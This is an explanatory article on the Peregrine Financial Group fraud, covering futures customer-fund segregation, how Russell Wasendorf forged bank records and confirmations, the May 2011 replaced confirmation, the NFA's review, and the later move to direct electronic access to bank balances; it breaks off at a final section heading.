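# Direct electronic access to bank balances after the Peregrine Financial fraud

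## Who holds futures customers' money and how it was checked on paper

Direct electronic access to bank balances lets a regulator or auditor get the balance of a firm's account straight from the bank rather than through the firm. US futures regulators adopted it after Peregrine Financial Group, a futures broker, collapsed in July 2012 with about $215 million of its customers' money missing. The owner, Russell Wasendorf, had hidden the shortfall for nearly twenty years by forging bank records. Before the collapse, regulators relied on Peregrine's own reports and on letters they thought they were exchanging with its bank by post.

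### What the broker does with the money

A futures contract is an agreement to buy or sell something, such as wheat, crude oil or a Treasury bond, at a fixed price on a later date. A farmer who sells wheat futures in spring knows then roughly what the harvest will fetch. The farmer trades through a futures commission merchant, or broker for short. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), the US futures regulator, gives the legal definition in its lawsuit against Peregrine's bank, *Complaint Seeking Permanent Injunction, Civil Monetary Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* (2013): a firm that solicits or accepts orders for futures and accepts money or other property to secure the trades. There were 115 such firms in 2012, according to written answers by Gary Gensler, then the CFTC's chairman, in the Senate Agriculture Committee's *Examining the Futures Markets* (2013), the record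 of a hearing held three weeks after Peregrine collapsed.

Futures prices can move a long way before a contract falls due, so each customer deposits a sum called margin at the start to secure the trades. The broker adds gains and deducts losses as the price moves. It passes part of the margin to a clearinghouse, which stands between buyers and sellers and guarantees the trades. The broker keeps the rest, and any surplus customers leave with it, mostly in banks. Peregrine had more than 24,000 customers when it failed.

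### What the law asked of the broker and the bank

Section 4d of the Commodity Exchange Act governs futures customers' money. A broker must "treat and deal with" what it receives from a customer as that customer's property (U.S. Code, 2005). It may not use one customer's deposit to support another's trades.

CFTC Regulation 1.20 applied this principle to bank accounts. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Customer funds to be segregated and separately accounted for* (2003), a broker had to put customers' money in a customer segregated account, whose name showed that the money belonged to customers and that the law set it apart. The broker could pool all its customers' money in one such account for convenience, and could invest it in certain permitted instruments. The Code of Federal Regulations (2013) has nearly the same text, so these terms applied throughout Peregrine's last nine years.

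The bank or other institution that keeps the account is its depository. Section 4d(b) forbids a depository to hold, dispose of or use the money as if it belonged to anyone except the broker's customers. Banks often advance money to a broker during the day and expect repayment by evening. The law firm Katten Muchin Rosenman asked whether a bank could take that repayment from the segregated account if the broker failed in the afternoon. The CFTC's *Acknowledgment Letters for Customer Funds and Secured Amount Funds* (2010) says it could not, because the bank lent to the broker and the money in the account belongs to the customers. However, Regulation 1.20 did not expressly require a depository to report the balance to a regulator.

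The regulation required the broker to obtain a letter in which the depository acknowledged that the broker had told it the deposits were customers' money, subject to the Act. A bank that had signed such a letter could hardly seize the account to recover a loan to the broker and then claim not to have known whose money it was. The broker kept the letter in its own files, and the regulation did not require it to send the CFTC a copy. A standard form for the letter, with the much fuller terms it has today, came only after Peregrine.

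Segregation exists so that customers can withdraw their money, or move it to another broker, even when their own broker is bankrupt. FIA's *Protection of Customer Funds* (2025), a guide from the futures industry's trade association, notes that no industry-wide insurance fund covers a shortfall in customer money. The exchange operator CME Group has a fund for farmers and ranchers, which pays an individual up to $25,000. Otherwise, the customers of a failed broker share whatever is left in proportion to their claims.

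### Who examined whom

The CFTC generally left the examination of brokers to self-regulatory organizations, meaning the exchanges and the National Futures Association (NFA). Since a broker can belong to several of these organizations, they agreed among themselves which one would examine it. The NFA examined Peregrine. *Enhancing Protections Afforded Customers and Customer Funds Held by Futures Commission Merchants* (2012), the CFTC's proposal for new rules after the collapse, describes how the agency examined the self-regulators and had recently begun to pull a small sample of their working papers each quarter.

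Gensler told the senators, "We examine the examiners." The CFTC relied on this approach because its examinations team had only 46 people, 35 of them audit staff. They oversaw four self-regulators, which were together responsible for more than 4,341 registered persons and firms. The agency could still examine a broker directly when it saw cause. It reviewed Peregrine in 2007 and 2008 and found nothing, according to InvestmentNews' *Peregrine's fraud went undetected in two U.S. agency reviews* (2012).

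Each broker also had to hire an independent certified public accountant to audit its annual accounts. CFTC rules required the auditor to test the broker's internal controls as well, and to report any weakness serious enough to endanger the segregated money. Peregrine's auditor was Jeannie Veraja-Snelling, who practiced alone in a Chicago suburb.

Between examinations, regulators relied on what the broker sent them. By noon each business day, the broker had to calculate whether it had held enough customer money at the previous day's close. It filed unaudited accounts every month and audited ones every year, and had to give notice if it fell short. None of this let a regulator see the bank account. At the hearing, Gensler said the CFTC would be "hard pressed" to tell if a broker was moving customers' money in and out during the day, because it had no online access to the accounts.

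### The segregation calculation

The daily calculation subtracts what the broker owes its customers from the money held in segregated accounts. A positive result is an excess and a negative one is a shortfall.

Take an invented broker with four customers. At Tuesday's close its books show that it owes Ames $40 million, Baker $30 million and Cole $25 million. Dunn has lost more than he deposited and owes the broker $3 million. The amount to segregate is $95 million, not $92 million, because the CFTC's *Description of Report Data Fields* defines it as the sum of the accounts with a positive balance. Dunn's debt does not reduce it. If it did, the broker would in effect be covering Dunn's loss with Ames's money. Writing b for each customer's balance, the rule is

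excess = money held − sum of max(b, 0) over all customers.

The broker reports $70 million at its bank and $30 million at the clearinghouse, which gives an excess of $5 million that is the broker's own money. FIA explains that brokers leave this cushion in the account so that a customer's default or late payment does not cause a shortfall, and that while the money is there, it is held only for the customers' benefit. The table shows the same evening with a bank balance of $20 million instead.

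| | As the broker reports it | If the bank holds only $20 million |
|---|---|---|
| At the bank | $70 million | $20 million |
| At the clearinghouse | $30 million | $30 million |
| Total held | $100 million | $50 million |
| Owed to Ames, Baker and Cole | $95 million | $95 million |
| Excess or shortfall | $5 million excess | $45 million shortfall |

An outsider can catch this lie by asking the bank. The amount owed is harder to check. It comes from the broker's own books, which record each customer's positions, deposits, gains and losses. The bank can't confirm it because it sees only a single pooled account. Suppose the broker takes $25 million out of the bank and deletes Cole's balance from its books the same evening. It now holds $75 million and appears to owe $70 million. The excess is still $5 million, and the bank would truthfully confirm the $75 million. Only Cole, or an examiner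 who thought to ask Cole, could show that anything was wrong.

Peregrine falsified the amount of customer money it held. A bank can check that figure, but getting the bank's answer was difficult.

### A bank confirmation by post

Any check of this kind involves a reporter that states a fact about itself, an outside record holder whose records show whether the statement is true, and a checker that compares the statement with the records. Here the broker was the reporter, its depository was the record holder, and the NFA, the CFTC and the outside auditor were all checkers.

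Most of what a checker saw during an examination came through the firm that reported the balances. *Testimony of Daniel J. Roth* (Roth, 2012), given by the NFA's president, lists the records that Peregrine falsified, including bank statements, printouts of online balances, deposit slips, ledgers and daily reconciliations. Comparing such records with one another shows only whether they agree. The bank confirmation was meant to be an exception, because the bank itself would state the balance at the checker's request and return the statement to the checker.

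Until 2012 this was normally a paper form. The steps below combine two accounts. The NFA described its own procedure in the Senate Agriculture Committee's record, and the CFTC (2013) described Veraja-Snelling's when it barred her from practicing before the commission.

1. Someone fills in the form with the name and number of the account and the date in question, leaving the balance blank. The NFA did this itself. In the outside audit, Peregrine's accounting staff did it for the auditor. A broker that prepares the form decides which account the bank will look up, and it can also put a false address for the bank on the page.

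2. The broker signs the form to authorize the bank to answer, since a bank will not ordinarily disclose a client's balance to a stranger. The signature tells the broker that a check is coming and for which date. A broker that wants time can be slow to sign.

3. The checker needs an address for the bank. The NFA took it from the acknowledgment letter it had received for the account. Veraja-Snelling took it from Peregrine's staff. A broker that can supply the address, or the letter on which it appears, can send the request anywhere.

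4. The checker posts the form. The point of doing this in person is to keep the broker from holding the form back or swapping it for another. Veraja-Snelling did post hers, in an envelope that Peregrine's staff had given her.

5. An officer of the bank looks up the balance, writes it in by hand and signs. If the envelope has gone astray, whoever opens it can do the same. A checker who has never met the officer has little to compare the signature with.

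6. The bank mails the form directly to the checker. A true reply is safe from the broker on this leg unless the broker can get at the mail. But a reply that arrives in the right envelope does not prove that the request reached the bank.

7. The checker compares the balance on the form with the one the broker reported. Where the broker has produced both, they match to the cent.

The broker could interfere at nearly every step, but some steps mattered more than others. A broker that delayed signing the request could gain a few days. One that controlled the address could receive the request and write the reply itself, even if the checker posted the request carefully and the reply came back directly. The address would not necessarily look odd. Wasendorf used a post office box, and the NFA told the committee that large banks commonly have confirmation requests sent to one because letters to a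 street address easily get lost in a big institution.

The paper checks by both Peregrine's auditor and the NFA failed. The CFTC found that the auditor, Veraja-Snelling, had handled the confirmations improperly by relying on the broker's staff for both the form and the recipient. The NFA wrote and mailed its own forms, but its requests also went to a post office box. It had taken the address from the acknowledgment letter, which the regulation left the broker to obtain and keep, and Peregrine's letter was forged too. Roth maintained that the NFA's examiners had followed the audit steps of the Joint Audit Committee, the body in which the self-regulators agree how to examine brokers. If that is right, filling in and posting the forms more carefully would not have been enough.

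In 2009, before the collapse, the CFTC proposed that brokers file their acknowledgment letters with the agency. The Joint Audit Committee supported the plan but questioned the benefit of collecting the letters without the documents needed to verify them, according to the CFTC's 2010 account.

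## How Wasendorf forged the bank's records, 1992 to 2012

The forged acknowledgment letter concerned a real account. Peregrine opened it at Firstar in August 1992, seven months after registering as a broker. Firstar bought U.S. Bank's parent company in 2001 and took over its name, but the account number, which ended in 1845, stayed the same. Customers' checks went into the account at the bank's branch in Cedar Falls, Iowa, and other customer money came by wire from an account Peregrine kept at JPMorgan Chase. Peregrine misstated only the balance of the account, which the bank's own records also called a customer segregated account.

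More than $325 million flowed through the account between May 2005 and June 2012. According to the CFTC's complaint against the bank, the balance averaged about $15.7 million over those years, fell as low as $177,000 and never passed $54 million. The table compares the account's actual balances with those in Peregrine's records. The 2004 figures come from the complaint, and the others are findings by the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Illinois in its *Default Judgment Order of Permanent Injunction and Other Ancillary Relief* (2013) against Peregrine and Wasendorf.

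| Date | Balance in Peregrine's records | Balance at the bank |
|---|---|---|
| August 31, 2004 | $90.1 million | no more than $54 million |
| February 28, 2010 | about $207 million | under $10 million |
| March 30, 2011 | about $218 million | under $10 million |
| July 9, 2012 | about $225 million | about $5 million |

Most of the hole was therefore old by the time anyone found it. At least $197 million had gone by February 2010.

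### How the forgeries began

The fullest account of the method is the signed statement Wasendorf left when he attempted suicide on July 9, 2012. Prosecutors released parts of it with their criminal complaint. He admitted the main facts again when he pleaded guilty that September, and he is serving a 50-year sentence. According to The Gazette, an FBI agent testified that the bureau had corroborated the statement and recovered false documents. Wasendorf may have wanted to protect others at the firm, including his son, who was its president, and he plainly resented the regulators, so either motive could have biased his account.

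Wasendorf traced the fraud to 1993. By his account, summarized in UPI's *Peregrine CEO says he was pushed to cheat* (2012), the CFTC audited Peregrine on site six times in five months, found a "technical violation" and increased the capital, or money of its own, that the firm had to hold against losses. Wasendorf had no more to put in. "Should I go out of business or cheat?" he wrote, in a passage quoted in CNNMoney's *PFG founder Wasendorf arrested in fraud case* (2012). Prosecutors said that he began by stealing $250,000 to keep the firm in business and hid the theft with a copying machine, according to Accounting Today's *Peregrine CEO Wasendorf Gets 50 Years for Stealing $215M from Clients*. They also said that Peregrine never made a profit after that.

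farmdoc daily, a University of Illinois site, dates the systematic forgery only from 2006. The plea agreement is better evidence, and in it Wasendorf admitted forging bank statements and confirmations from the early 1990s. At first he had two banks' statements to forge, Firstar's and Harris Bank's. Then he closed the Harris account, which left him with one. FraudBytes' *Peregrine Financial Group* (2012), a blog post that reproduces much of the confession, has his list of tools: Photoshop, Excel, scanners, and laser and inkjet printers.

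### The arithmetic of a forged statement

Wasendorf received the genuine bank statement by mail, used it to make a counterfeit, and passed the counterfeit to Peregrine's accounting department within a few hours. He secretly withdrew customers' money, left the withdrawals off the forged statement and inflated the balance, according to the U.S. Attorney's office, as quoted by Courthouse News. Prosecutors said at his sentencing that he also invented large deposits.

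Take an invented month. The account opens with $20 million, customers deposit $6 million, and Wasendorf takes out $3 million. The bank's statement closes at $23 million. The counterfeit omits the withdrawal and closes at $26 million. The next counterfeit has to open at $26 million, so if he takes another $2 million that month, the forged balance ends up $5 million above the real one. In general,

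forged balance = real balance + all hidden withdrawals to date + all invented deposits to date.

The difference between the real balance and the forged one could shrink only if Wasendorf put money back. Even if he stopped stealing, he had to keep forging statements, because a single genuine one would reveal the whole shortfall, including money he had taken years before.

Wasendorf needed the real statement because his staff knew about many of the account's transactions. Customers' checks and incoming wires had to appear on the counterfeit with the right dates and amounts, and he could omit only transactions that nobody else knew about. He wrote that no one suspected the forgeries because he produced them so soon after the mail came. When online banking spread, he learned to fake online statements as well, and regulators "accepted them without question", according to the confession as quoted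 in MPR News' *Prosecutor* (2012).

### Keeping the real balance out of sight

Even a perfect forgery would have failed if someone had seen the original record or checked with the bank. Wasendorf guarded against this inside Peregrine, at the bank and in the mail.

Wasendorf ordered that the bank's statements come to him unopened, and only he could see the account online. Peregrine had grown from a one-man business in his basement to 241 employees, and he made up its procedures as it grew. When anyone questioned his authority, he wrote, "I would simply point out that I was the sole shareholder", as quoted in Fox Business' *PFG Chief Wasendorf Arrested on Charges of Lying to Regulators*.

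Wasendorf insisted that bank employees discuss the account with nobody at Peregrine except himself and his personal assistant. The bank recorded his instructions in its computer system, where the account's entry included the words "no account balance confirmations authorized on acct". Employees had to pass any inquiry to the relationship manager or to an assistant manager whom the CFTC calls Banker A. The agency alleges that the bank knew these demands were highly unusual but wanted to keep Wasendorf's goodwill. The bank had more than 30 accounts for him, his family and his companies. It kept the opening papers and signature cards for all of them except the 1845 account, for which it can find neither.

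Banker A had seen evidence of the discrepancy. She had reviewed the Peregrine financial statement that listed $90.1 million at her bank in August 2004, and she later admitted that the figure was "high". She estimated that the average balance was about $7.1 million. Despite the instruction against confirmations, Banker A answered a request from the NFA in 2011.

Wasendorf rented Post Office Box 706 in Cedar Falls and printed it on the counterfeit statements as the bank's address, so auditors sent their confirmation forms to him. He typed in "the amount I needed to show", forged a bank officer's signature and mailed the forms back.

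It is unclear when Wasendorf first rented the box. MPR News reported that he opened it in 2006 in U.S. Bank's name. Wasendorf wrote that it was originally in the name of Firstar, which had become U.S. Bank in 2001. He may have had the box for years and changed the name in 2006, or he may have kept using the old name after the merger, as Peregrine's accountants did in their 2004 financial statement, which still listed a "Firstar/U.S. Bank" account.

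An accountant at Peregrine who became suspicious would have had no login for the account. The bank's employees had instructions not to talk to her, and if she telephoned, they might well have told Wasendorf. If she wrote to the address on the statement, Wasendorf would have opened the letter. An outside auditor was only a little better off, because confirmation requests usually went to the post office box. An auditor who found the branch's real address could still have been refused because of the instruction against confirmations.

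### How honest staff produced false records

Statements alone would not have satisfied an examiner, so Wasendorf also forged the bank's confirmations, acknowledgment letters and printouts of its daily online balance summaries. In his Senate testimony, Roth also listed forged cashier's checks, deposit slips and bank receipts, which could serve as evidence of deposits that were never made.

Roth said Peregrine's internal ledgers, trial balances and reconciliations were false to the extent that they relied on the forged bank records. Wasendorf did not need to forge these internal records himself. In a reconciliation, an accountant compares the cash in the firm's ledger with the cash on the bank statement. If they differ, she looks for a reason, such as a check that has not cleared, and corrects any errors in the ledger. This normally catches mistakes because the bank is unlikely to make the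 same ones as the firm. At Peregrine, more careful reconciliation made the ledger match the forged statements more closely.

Staff then used the false balance in the segregation calculation, so they could do the calculation correctly and still arrive at an excess that did not exist. That result went into the daily segregation reports, and the same bank balance went into the monthly financial statements and the annual audited ones. Even customer statements that correctly showed what Peregrine owed could mislead, because customers took them to mean that the firm had the money to pay.

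An examiner who compared these records would find that they agreed, because they were all based on the same forgery. Regulators made much the same check a few months before the collapse. After MF Global, a larger broker, failed in 2011 with an estimated $1.6 billion of customer money missing, the CFTC led a review of 70 brokers, including Peregrine. In January 2012 it announced that they had all segregated their customers' funds properly. InvestmentNews reported that the review relied on the brokers' records and that officials did not confirm the balances independently.

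The claim that the staff knew nothing comes largely from Wasendorf, but it fits the other evidence. In his plea agreement he admitted giving forged statements to the accounting staff, which would have been odd if they knew about the fraud. At the sentencing, the prosecutor, Peter Deegan, said Wasendorf kept a second set of books to deceive company officials as well as regulators (Mehaffey, 2013, *Peregrine founder to serve 50 years in prison for fraud, embezzlement*). The two sides argued in court over whether the scheme was sophisticated. Wasendorf's lawyer, Jane Kelly, called it "quite simple", saying he took money out of an account, covered it with fake deposits, and used a copier and a post office box to keep the records from others. Each step was simple, but it was hard to repeat them for nearly twenty years without once letting a real statement through.

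### The auditors

Peregrine's accounting staff addressed the confirmation request for the outside auditor, Jeannie Veraja-Snelling, to Wasendorf's post office box. They had probably copied the address in good faith from the statements he gave them. He returned the form with a forged signature, and Peregrine's audited accounts for 2011 were overstated by more than $215 million.

Beyond her handling of one form, the CFTC found that she lacked the expertise to audit a futures broker and had not planned or staffed the audits adequately. Her tests of Peregrine's internal controls also missed that Wasendorf had sole control of the customer account and of the reporting on it. This last failure may have mattered most. If she had found the bank's real address herself, her request would have reached a bank with instructions not to answer it. But she could have asked the accounting staff who opened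 the bank statements, and an honest answer would have revealed what the forgeries could not hide, that only Wasendorf ever saw them. She settled the case in August 2013 and gave up her right to payment for the 2011 audit.

After the collapse, the NFA hired Berkeley Research Group, a consulting firm, to review its audits of Peregrine since 1995. RCM Alternatives' *PFGBest Update* (2013), a critical post on an industry blog, reports the less flattering findings. The NFA's examiners also did not realize that Wasendorf alone saw the bank's statements, and they did not review the outside auditor's work. Of the 23 NFA employees who had audited Peregrine, 18 had come straight from college. One person told the reviewers that the audits were "essentially a paper exercise".

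In its own announcement, the National Futures Association (2013) quoted a more favorable passage, in which the reviewers found that the association's auditors had "dutifully implemented" the required steps. The two accounts are compatible, because an examiner could complete every step in the program without learning who collected the mail.

### Where the money went

From June 2008 to June 2012, customers' money made up more than 94 percent of the $118 million or so that went into the account. The CFTC alleges that Wasendorf used more than 30 percent of the total for personal spending and his other companies. Its complaint gives these amounts:

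| Recipient or purpose | Amount |
|---|---|
| Wasendorf & Associates, his research and publishing firm | more than $13.5 million |
| Wasendorf Construction, which built and held Peregrine's offices | more than $10.5 million |
| My Verona, his restaurant in Cedar Falls | more than $5 million |
| A personal investment in Romania | more than $2.5 million |
| His wife Connie, as part of their divorce | about $2.5 million |
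| Wasendorf Air, which held his private airplane | more than $1.1 million |

To transfer money out of the account, Wasendorf only had to telephone or fax Banker A, who arranged it. On November 12, 2008, he moved almost $1.8 million to his companies in four transfers. The bank's procedures required its employees to verify every outgoing payment above $10,000 with Wasendorf himself.

The payments in the table total about $35 million, a small part of the $215 million. Wasendorf told federal agents that most of the rest had gone to meet rising capital requirements and to cover business losses. Stealing from a firm's customers to fund the firm makes sense if regulators are watching its capital, because money secretly taken from the customer account can come back as a contribution from the owner. The firm then appears to have more capital, and the forged statement hides the shortfall in the customer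 account.

Some evidence supports his explanation. Prosecutors agreed that he had used stolen money to bolster Peregrine's finances. According to RCM Alternatives, the Berkeley reviewers found that he had put more than $69 million into the firm between 2000 and 2011, while it accumulated losses of over $12 million, and that the NFA's auditors had raised no alarm about this. The reviewers later recommended that the NFA check where firms' capital contributions come from. But even if all of the $69 million came from customers, that sum and the $35 million would account for only about half of the missing money.

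Wasendorf also blamed regulators' fees and fines, though the fines were small. Brian Fox (2012), in *Confirmation.com’s Role Uncovering the PFGBest Fraud*, lists three penalties from Peregrine's history with the NFA, totaling $780,000. Fox founded Confirmation.com, an online service that auditors use to send confirmation requests to banks.

Deegan put more weight on the corporate jet, the Chicago penthouse and the restaurant, which never made money. He argued that the spending was part of the deception, saying that Wasendorf "made himself appear rich so auditors and regulators wouldn't look close enough".

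### Early warnings

The largest of those three penalties came in February 2012, but the earliest was the most relevant to the fraud. In December 1996 the NFA accused Peregrine of miscalculating its segregated funds, holding too little in them and failing to report the shortfall. The firm settled that case, which also covered misleading promotional material, for $75,000. By his own account, Wasendorf had already been stealing for about three years, but the case did not expose the forgeries.

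Fox describes two later warnings that came closer to identifying the fraud. In 2004, a customer wrote to the NFA and the CFTC with concerns that Peregrine was misusing its customers' money. In 2009, someone anonymously asked the NFA to check whether Peregrine's bank account information was accurate. If that tip reached the NFA as Fox describes it, then three years before the firm collapsed, the regulator had a reason to look at the records Wasendorf was forging.

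By contrast, the Berkeley review found no customer complaints or whistleblowing attempts about Wasendorf's fraud, according to the National Futures Association (NFA). The review covered more than 190,000 NFA documents and interviews with 32 people, including the founder of Confirmation.com.

These accounts conflict, and both come from interested parties. Fox sells the service that the NFA turned to in 2012, and his slides give no source for either warning. The NFA commissioned and paid for the review of its own conduct. The reviewers might have left out the 2004 letter because it did not concern the forgeries specifically. It is harder to explain why they would leave out a tip about the accuracy of Peregrine's bank information, if they knew of it.

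## 2011: the true balance reaches the regulator and is replaced

In May 2011, fourteen months before Peregrine collapsed, a U.S. Bank employee told the NFA the true balance of the 1845 account. One business day later, Wasendorf sent the NFA a forged correction, and the NFA believed it.

### The two forms

The most reliable account comes from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Iowa's *Order* (2014), a ruling in the CFTC's lawsuit against the bank. The court ruled after both sides had questioned witnesses under oath, and it listed these events among the undisputed facts.

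The NFA was auditing Peregrine and wanted the bank to confirm the balance. The NFA's form gave Wasendorf's post office box as the branch's address, so he would normally have received the request and answered it himself. But Peregrine's compliance officer, who knew nothing of the fraud, asked the bank to respond. On Friday, May 13, assistant manager Hope Timmerman (Banker A in the CFTC's complaint) e-mailed the NFA to confirm that the account held $7,181,336.36, although Peregrine had been reporting more than $200 million.

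Wasendorf had banned balance confirmations in January 2008, and in October 2009 he had ordered that inquiries be referred to Timmerman or the relationship manager. He had also repeatedly asked to be told about anyone who inquired. Timmerman never asked him why, and it is unclear why she answered this time.

Wasendorf soon learned of Timmerman's reply. He told her it contained a mistake and asked for a copy of the form she had received, and she gave him one. The next business day, he sent the NFA a "corrected" form with a balance of $218,650,550.96 and Timmerman's forged signature. The court found that the NFA accepted it without question and investigated no further.

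Wasendorf had good reason to choose that figure, because it matched the balance of about $218 million that Peregrine had reported for March 2011. The NFA had probably asked for a balance from around that date. If so, the forged form agreed with the number already in the NFA's files.

### Conflicting accounts of the episode

The Wall Street Journal first reported the story in July 2012, citing an unnamed person familiar with the investigation. In the passage reproduced by RCM Alternatives, this person described a reply showing less than $10 million and, a few days later, a fax showing more than $200 million. Investigators believed the fax came from a number Wasendorf controlled.

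Roth testified to the Senate on August 1, after that report. He said that after Peregrine collapsed, the bank's manager told the NFA that the balances on the 2010 and 2011 confirmations were inflated. That was true of the forged form, but Roth did not mention the genuine one. He also said that the NFA had mailed its requests to the post office box, so a senator would have concluded that the bank never had a chance to answer. Roth warned that the full facts were not yet known, and he may have been unsure whether the Journal's source was right.

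In September Wasendorf's son, Russell Jr., sued U.S. Bank. His lawsuit put the replacement figure at $221 million, according to Insurance Journal (2012). CBS News reported his allegation that someone "identifying herself as Timmerman" had contacted the auditors three days after the true answer. If a woman telephoned, Wasendorf had a helper, but the phrase could equally describe a form with Timmerman's signature, and neither the CFTC nor the court mentions a call. Tom Joyce, a senior vice president of the bank, called the suit "entirely without merit" and said no employee had committed misconduct.

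| Account | True balance | Replacement | How the replacement arrived |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wall Street Journal, July 2012 | under $10 million | over $200 million | by fax, a few days later |
| Roth, August 2012 | no mention | "inflated" | no mention |
| Russell Wasendorf Jr.'s lawsuit, September 2012 | about $7 million | $221 million | from someone claiming to be Timmerman, three days later |
| CFTC's complaint, June 2013 | $7.1 million | $218,650,550 | from Wasendorf, route not given |
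| District court, November 2014 | $7,181,336.36 | $218,650,550.96 | from Wasendorf, on the next business day |

The accounts that describe both answers agree that the NFA received the true balance and then a false one. Their timing is also consistent, since the next business day after a Friday is three days later. Only the Journal's anonymous source supports the fax detail, and only the court's order says that the NFA accepted the false balance.

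A more important disagreement is over how Wasendorf found out. The CFTC alleged that Timmerman told him, but the court, which had the evidence before it, left open whether it was Timmerman or the compliance officer. Either could have told him innocently, since the compliance officer worked for Wasendorf and Timmerman had a standing request from him to report any inquiry.

The court nevertheless thought that a jury could find the bank had acted in bad faith after May 13. Timmerman had a form with the wrong address for her own branch, and a client who had forbidden confirmations now wanted a copy of it. U.S. Bank replied that noticing the address would not necessarily have led her to uncover the fraud. The CFTC also relied on the $90.1 million balance in Peregrine's 2004 financial statement, but the court noted that the agency's evidence did not show what the account actually held that year.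 The bank settled with the CFTC for $18 million, so no jury decided the matter.

Nothing in the court's account shows that Timmerman knew what balance Peregrine had reported for 2011. The NFA had both numbers.

### What the Berkeley reviewers found

A committee of NFA directors had hired Berkeley Research Group in August 2012. Its reviewers examined 190,000 documents, mostly e-mails and their attachments, totaling more than three million pages. They also interviewed 32 people: 25 current or former NFA employees, five former Peregrine officials (including Wasendorf), the court-appointed receiver, and the founder of Confirmation.com.

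That list leaves out U.S. Bank's employees. The reviewers could establish what the NFA's staff did with the two forms, but they did not hear from Timmerman about how she came to answer or whom she told.

According to RCM Alternatives' summary of the findings about May 2011, the NFA's field supervisor did not compare the balance on the bank's form with Peregrine's documents. The staff auditor who assembled the paperwork did not report the discrepancy to anyone more senior and accepted the corrected copy, assuming the supervisor would handle it. RCM Alternatives was hostile to the NFA, and this division of blame depends on its summary. The court's finding independently supports the outcome.

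Inexperience probably contributed. Eighteen of the 23 auditors had come straight from college, and the reviewers found that supervisors often had less than two years' experience. Auditors said that the NFA's work environment did not encourage junior staff to ask questions. Some found Peregrine's compliance director intimidating, but the right supervisors never heard about it. Lynch and Saphir had already reported for Reuters in July 2012 that the NFA often sent new graduates to examine complex firms.

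But noticing the difference between $7 million and $218 million takes little experience. The NFA also knew that some firms forged bank documents. The reviewers noted that its managers and field supervisors had spotted forgeries elsewhere, and Roth told the senators about several such cases.

The reviewers concluded overall that the NFA had conducted its audits "in a competent fashion". This conclusion has some support, since Wasendorf had forged nearly every kind of record an auditor would ask for, and the NFA's staff had followed the prescribed program. Even in May 2011, they obtained a signed confirmation that agreed with Peregrine's books, as a completed audit file should contain. But the conclusion is harder to accept for that audit, because auditors ask a bank for a balance in order to compare it with the client's figure.

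The NFA quoted the favorable conclusion when it announced the results on January 31, 2013. The next day, Finberg's *NFA Ignores Independent Audit Criticism and Pats Themselves On The Back* (2013) listed seven critical findings that he said the announcement had omitted. One was that some NFA auditors did not learn until 2012 that Peregrine's outside auditor worked alone. Another was that they raised no significant concerns about Peregrine's reverse repurchase agreements, in which a firm buys securities from a party that promises to buy them back.

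Karen Wuertz, a senior vice president of the NFA, replied for the association in Finberg's *NFA Responds to Forex Magnates About BRG Report* (2013). She acknowledged that the review was critical in places, but said the announcement had summarized the criticism and promised to carry out every recommendation. She matched each of the seven findings to a passage in the announcement. One finding, for example, was that auditors had not known that only Wasendorf saw the original bank statements. For this she pointed to a recommendation to test firms' internal controls more. Her reply is a fair answer to the charge that the NFA ignored the criticism, but nobody could have learned from that recommendation what the auditors had missed. Neither the announcement nor Finberg's list mentioned the May 2011 confirmation, which was worse than any of the seven findings.

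The reviewers made 21 recommendations, and the board of the National Futures Association (NFA) accepted them all. According to the NFA, the recommendations covered the hiring, training and supervision of auditors. They included more professional skepticism, more testing of outside auditors' qualifications and better ways to identify risks at brokers. Roth said the NFA had already recruited more experienced supervisors and told its managers to spend more time in the field. RCM Alternatives thought the recommendations were sensible but the accountability was weak, since senior management stayed on and four executives gave up only a year's bonus.

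All of this might make auditors more alert, but the topics the NFA announced do not include what to do when they receive two different balances from the same bank.

### A rule for conflicting answers

The NFA's staff seem to have let the second form replace the first, as a correction does in ordinary paperwork. This is dangerous when the firm being checked may be lying. If the firm learns that the regulator has the true balance, it can send another form with a false one, so the latest form is the one it is most likely to have written itself.

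The auditors needed to know whether the bank had sent the second form. Its agreement with Peregrine's books didn't establish this, because the form would have matched whether the bank had corrected a genuine mistake or Wasendorf had written it. In 2012, RCM Alternatives asked why nobody had called the bank back or checked where the fax came from.

A simple rule for such cases could run as follows:

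1. The checker compares every answer with the reported balance on the day it arrives. If deposits and withdrawals in transit cannot explain the difference, the balance is in dispute, and a senior person must be told that day.
2. Until someone resolves the dispute, the checker counts only the lowest answer as money held.
3. No later document can settle the dispute, whoever appears to have signed it. The checker must call the record holder, using a number that came neither from the reporter nor from any of the disputed documents. The checker asks for the balance again and asks whether the record holder sent each answer.
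4. If the reporter says the money is somewhere else, the checker confirms that with whoever is supposed to hold it, for the same date.

Applied to May 13, 2011, with the figure on the forged form standing in for Peregrine's reported balance, the comparison gives

$218,650,550.96 − $7,181,336.36 = $211,469,214.60.

Neither checks in the mail nor Peregrine's cushion of its own money could explain a gap of that size. Peregrine reported a cushion of between $6 million and $20 million, according to U.S. Bank's court filings. On the bank's figure alone, customers' accounts would have been more than $190 million short.

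The balance could still have had an innocent explanation. Timmerman might have looked up the wrong account, since Wasendorf and his companies had so many. The money might have been in another bank, and a broker could lawfully empty one segregated account if the others held enough. It might also have been in securities. Until June 2009 U.S. Bank had invested cash from the 1845 account in repurchase agreements, so an auditor who remembered that arrangement might have expected a low cash balance. The NFA could have checked all of these possibilities with a few calls, and doing so before freezing the firm's accounts would have been sensible, because a mistaken freeze could ruin an honest broker.

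The forged form would have arrived on Monday, but under the third step it would not have settled what the balance was. The auditor would have found the branch's number independently and asked for Timmerman. The wording of the question would have mattered, because Wasendorf had already told her that her confirmation contained a mistake. If the auditor had asked whether there had been one, she might have said yes. If asked to read the balance from the bank's system, she would again have said about $7 million, and she could have said at once that she had not signed the second form. She might have told Wasendorf about the call, but he could not have changed the bank's ledger.

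Most of the money was already gone by May 2011, when the gap between the reported and real balances was about $211 million. It was about $220 million when Peregrine failed fourteen months later. Catching the fraud in May 2011 would have done little for customers whose money was already missing, but it would have protected people who sent Peregrine new deposits after that.

The rule also works only if the auditors receive at least one true answer. In 2010 the NFA received a confirmation with an inflated balance, and there is no sign that the bank sent another, so the auditors had no conflict to resolve. They had one in 2011 only because Peregrine's compliance officer asked the bank to reply.

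## July 2012: electronic confirmation and the discovery

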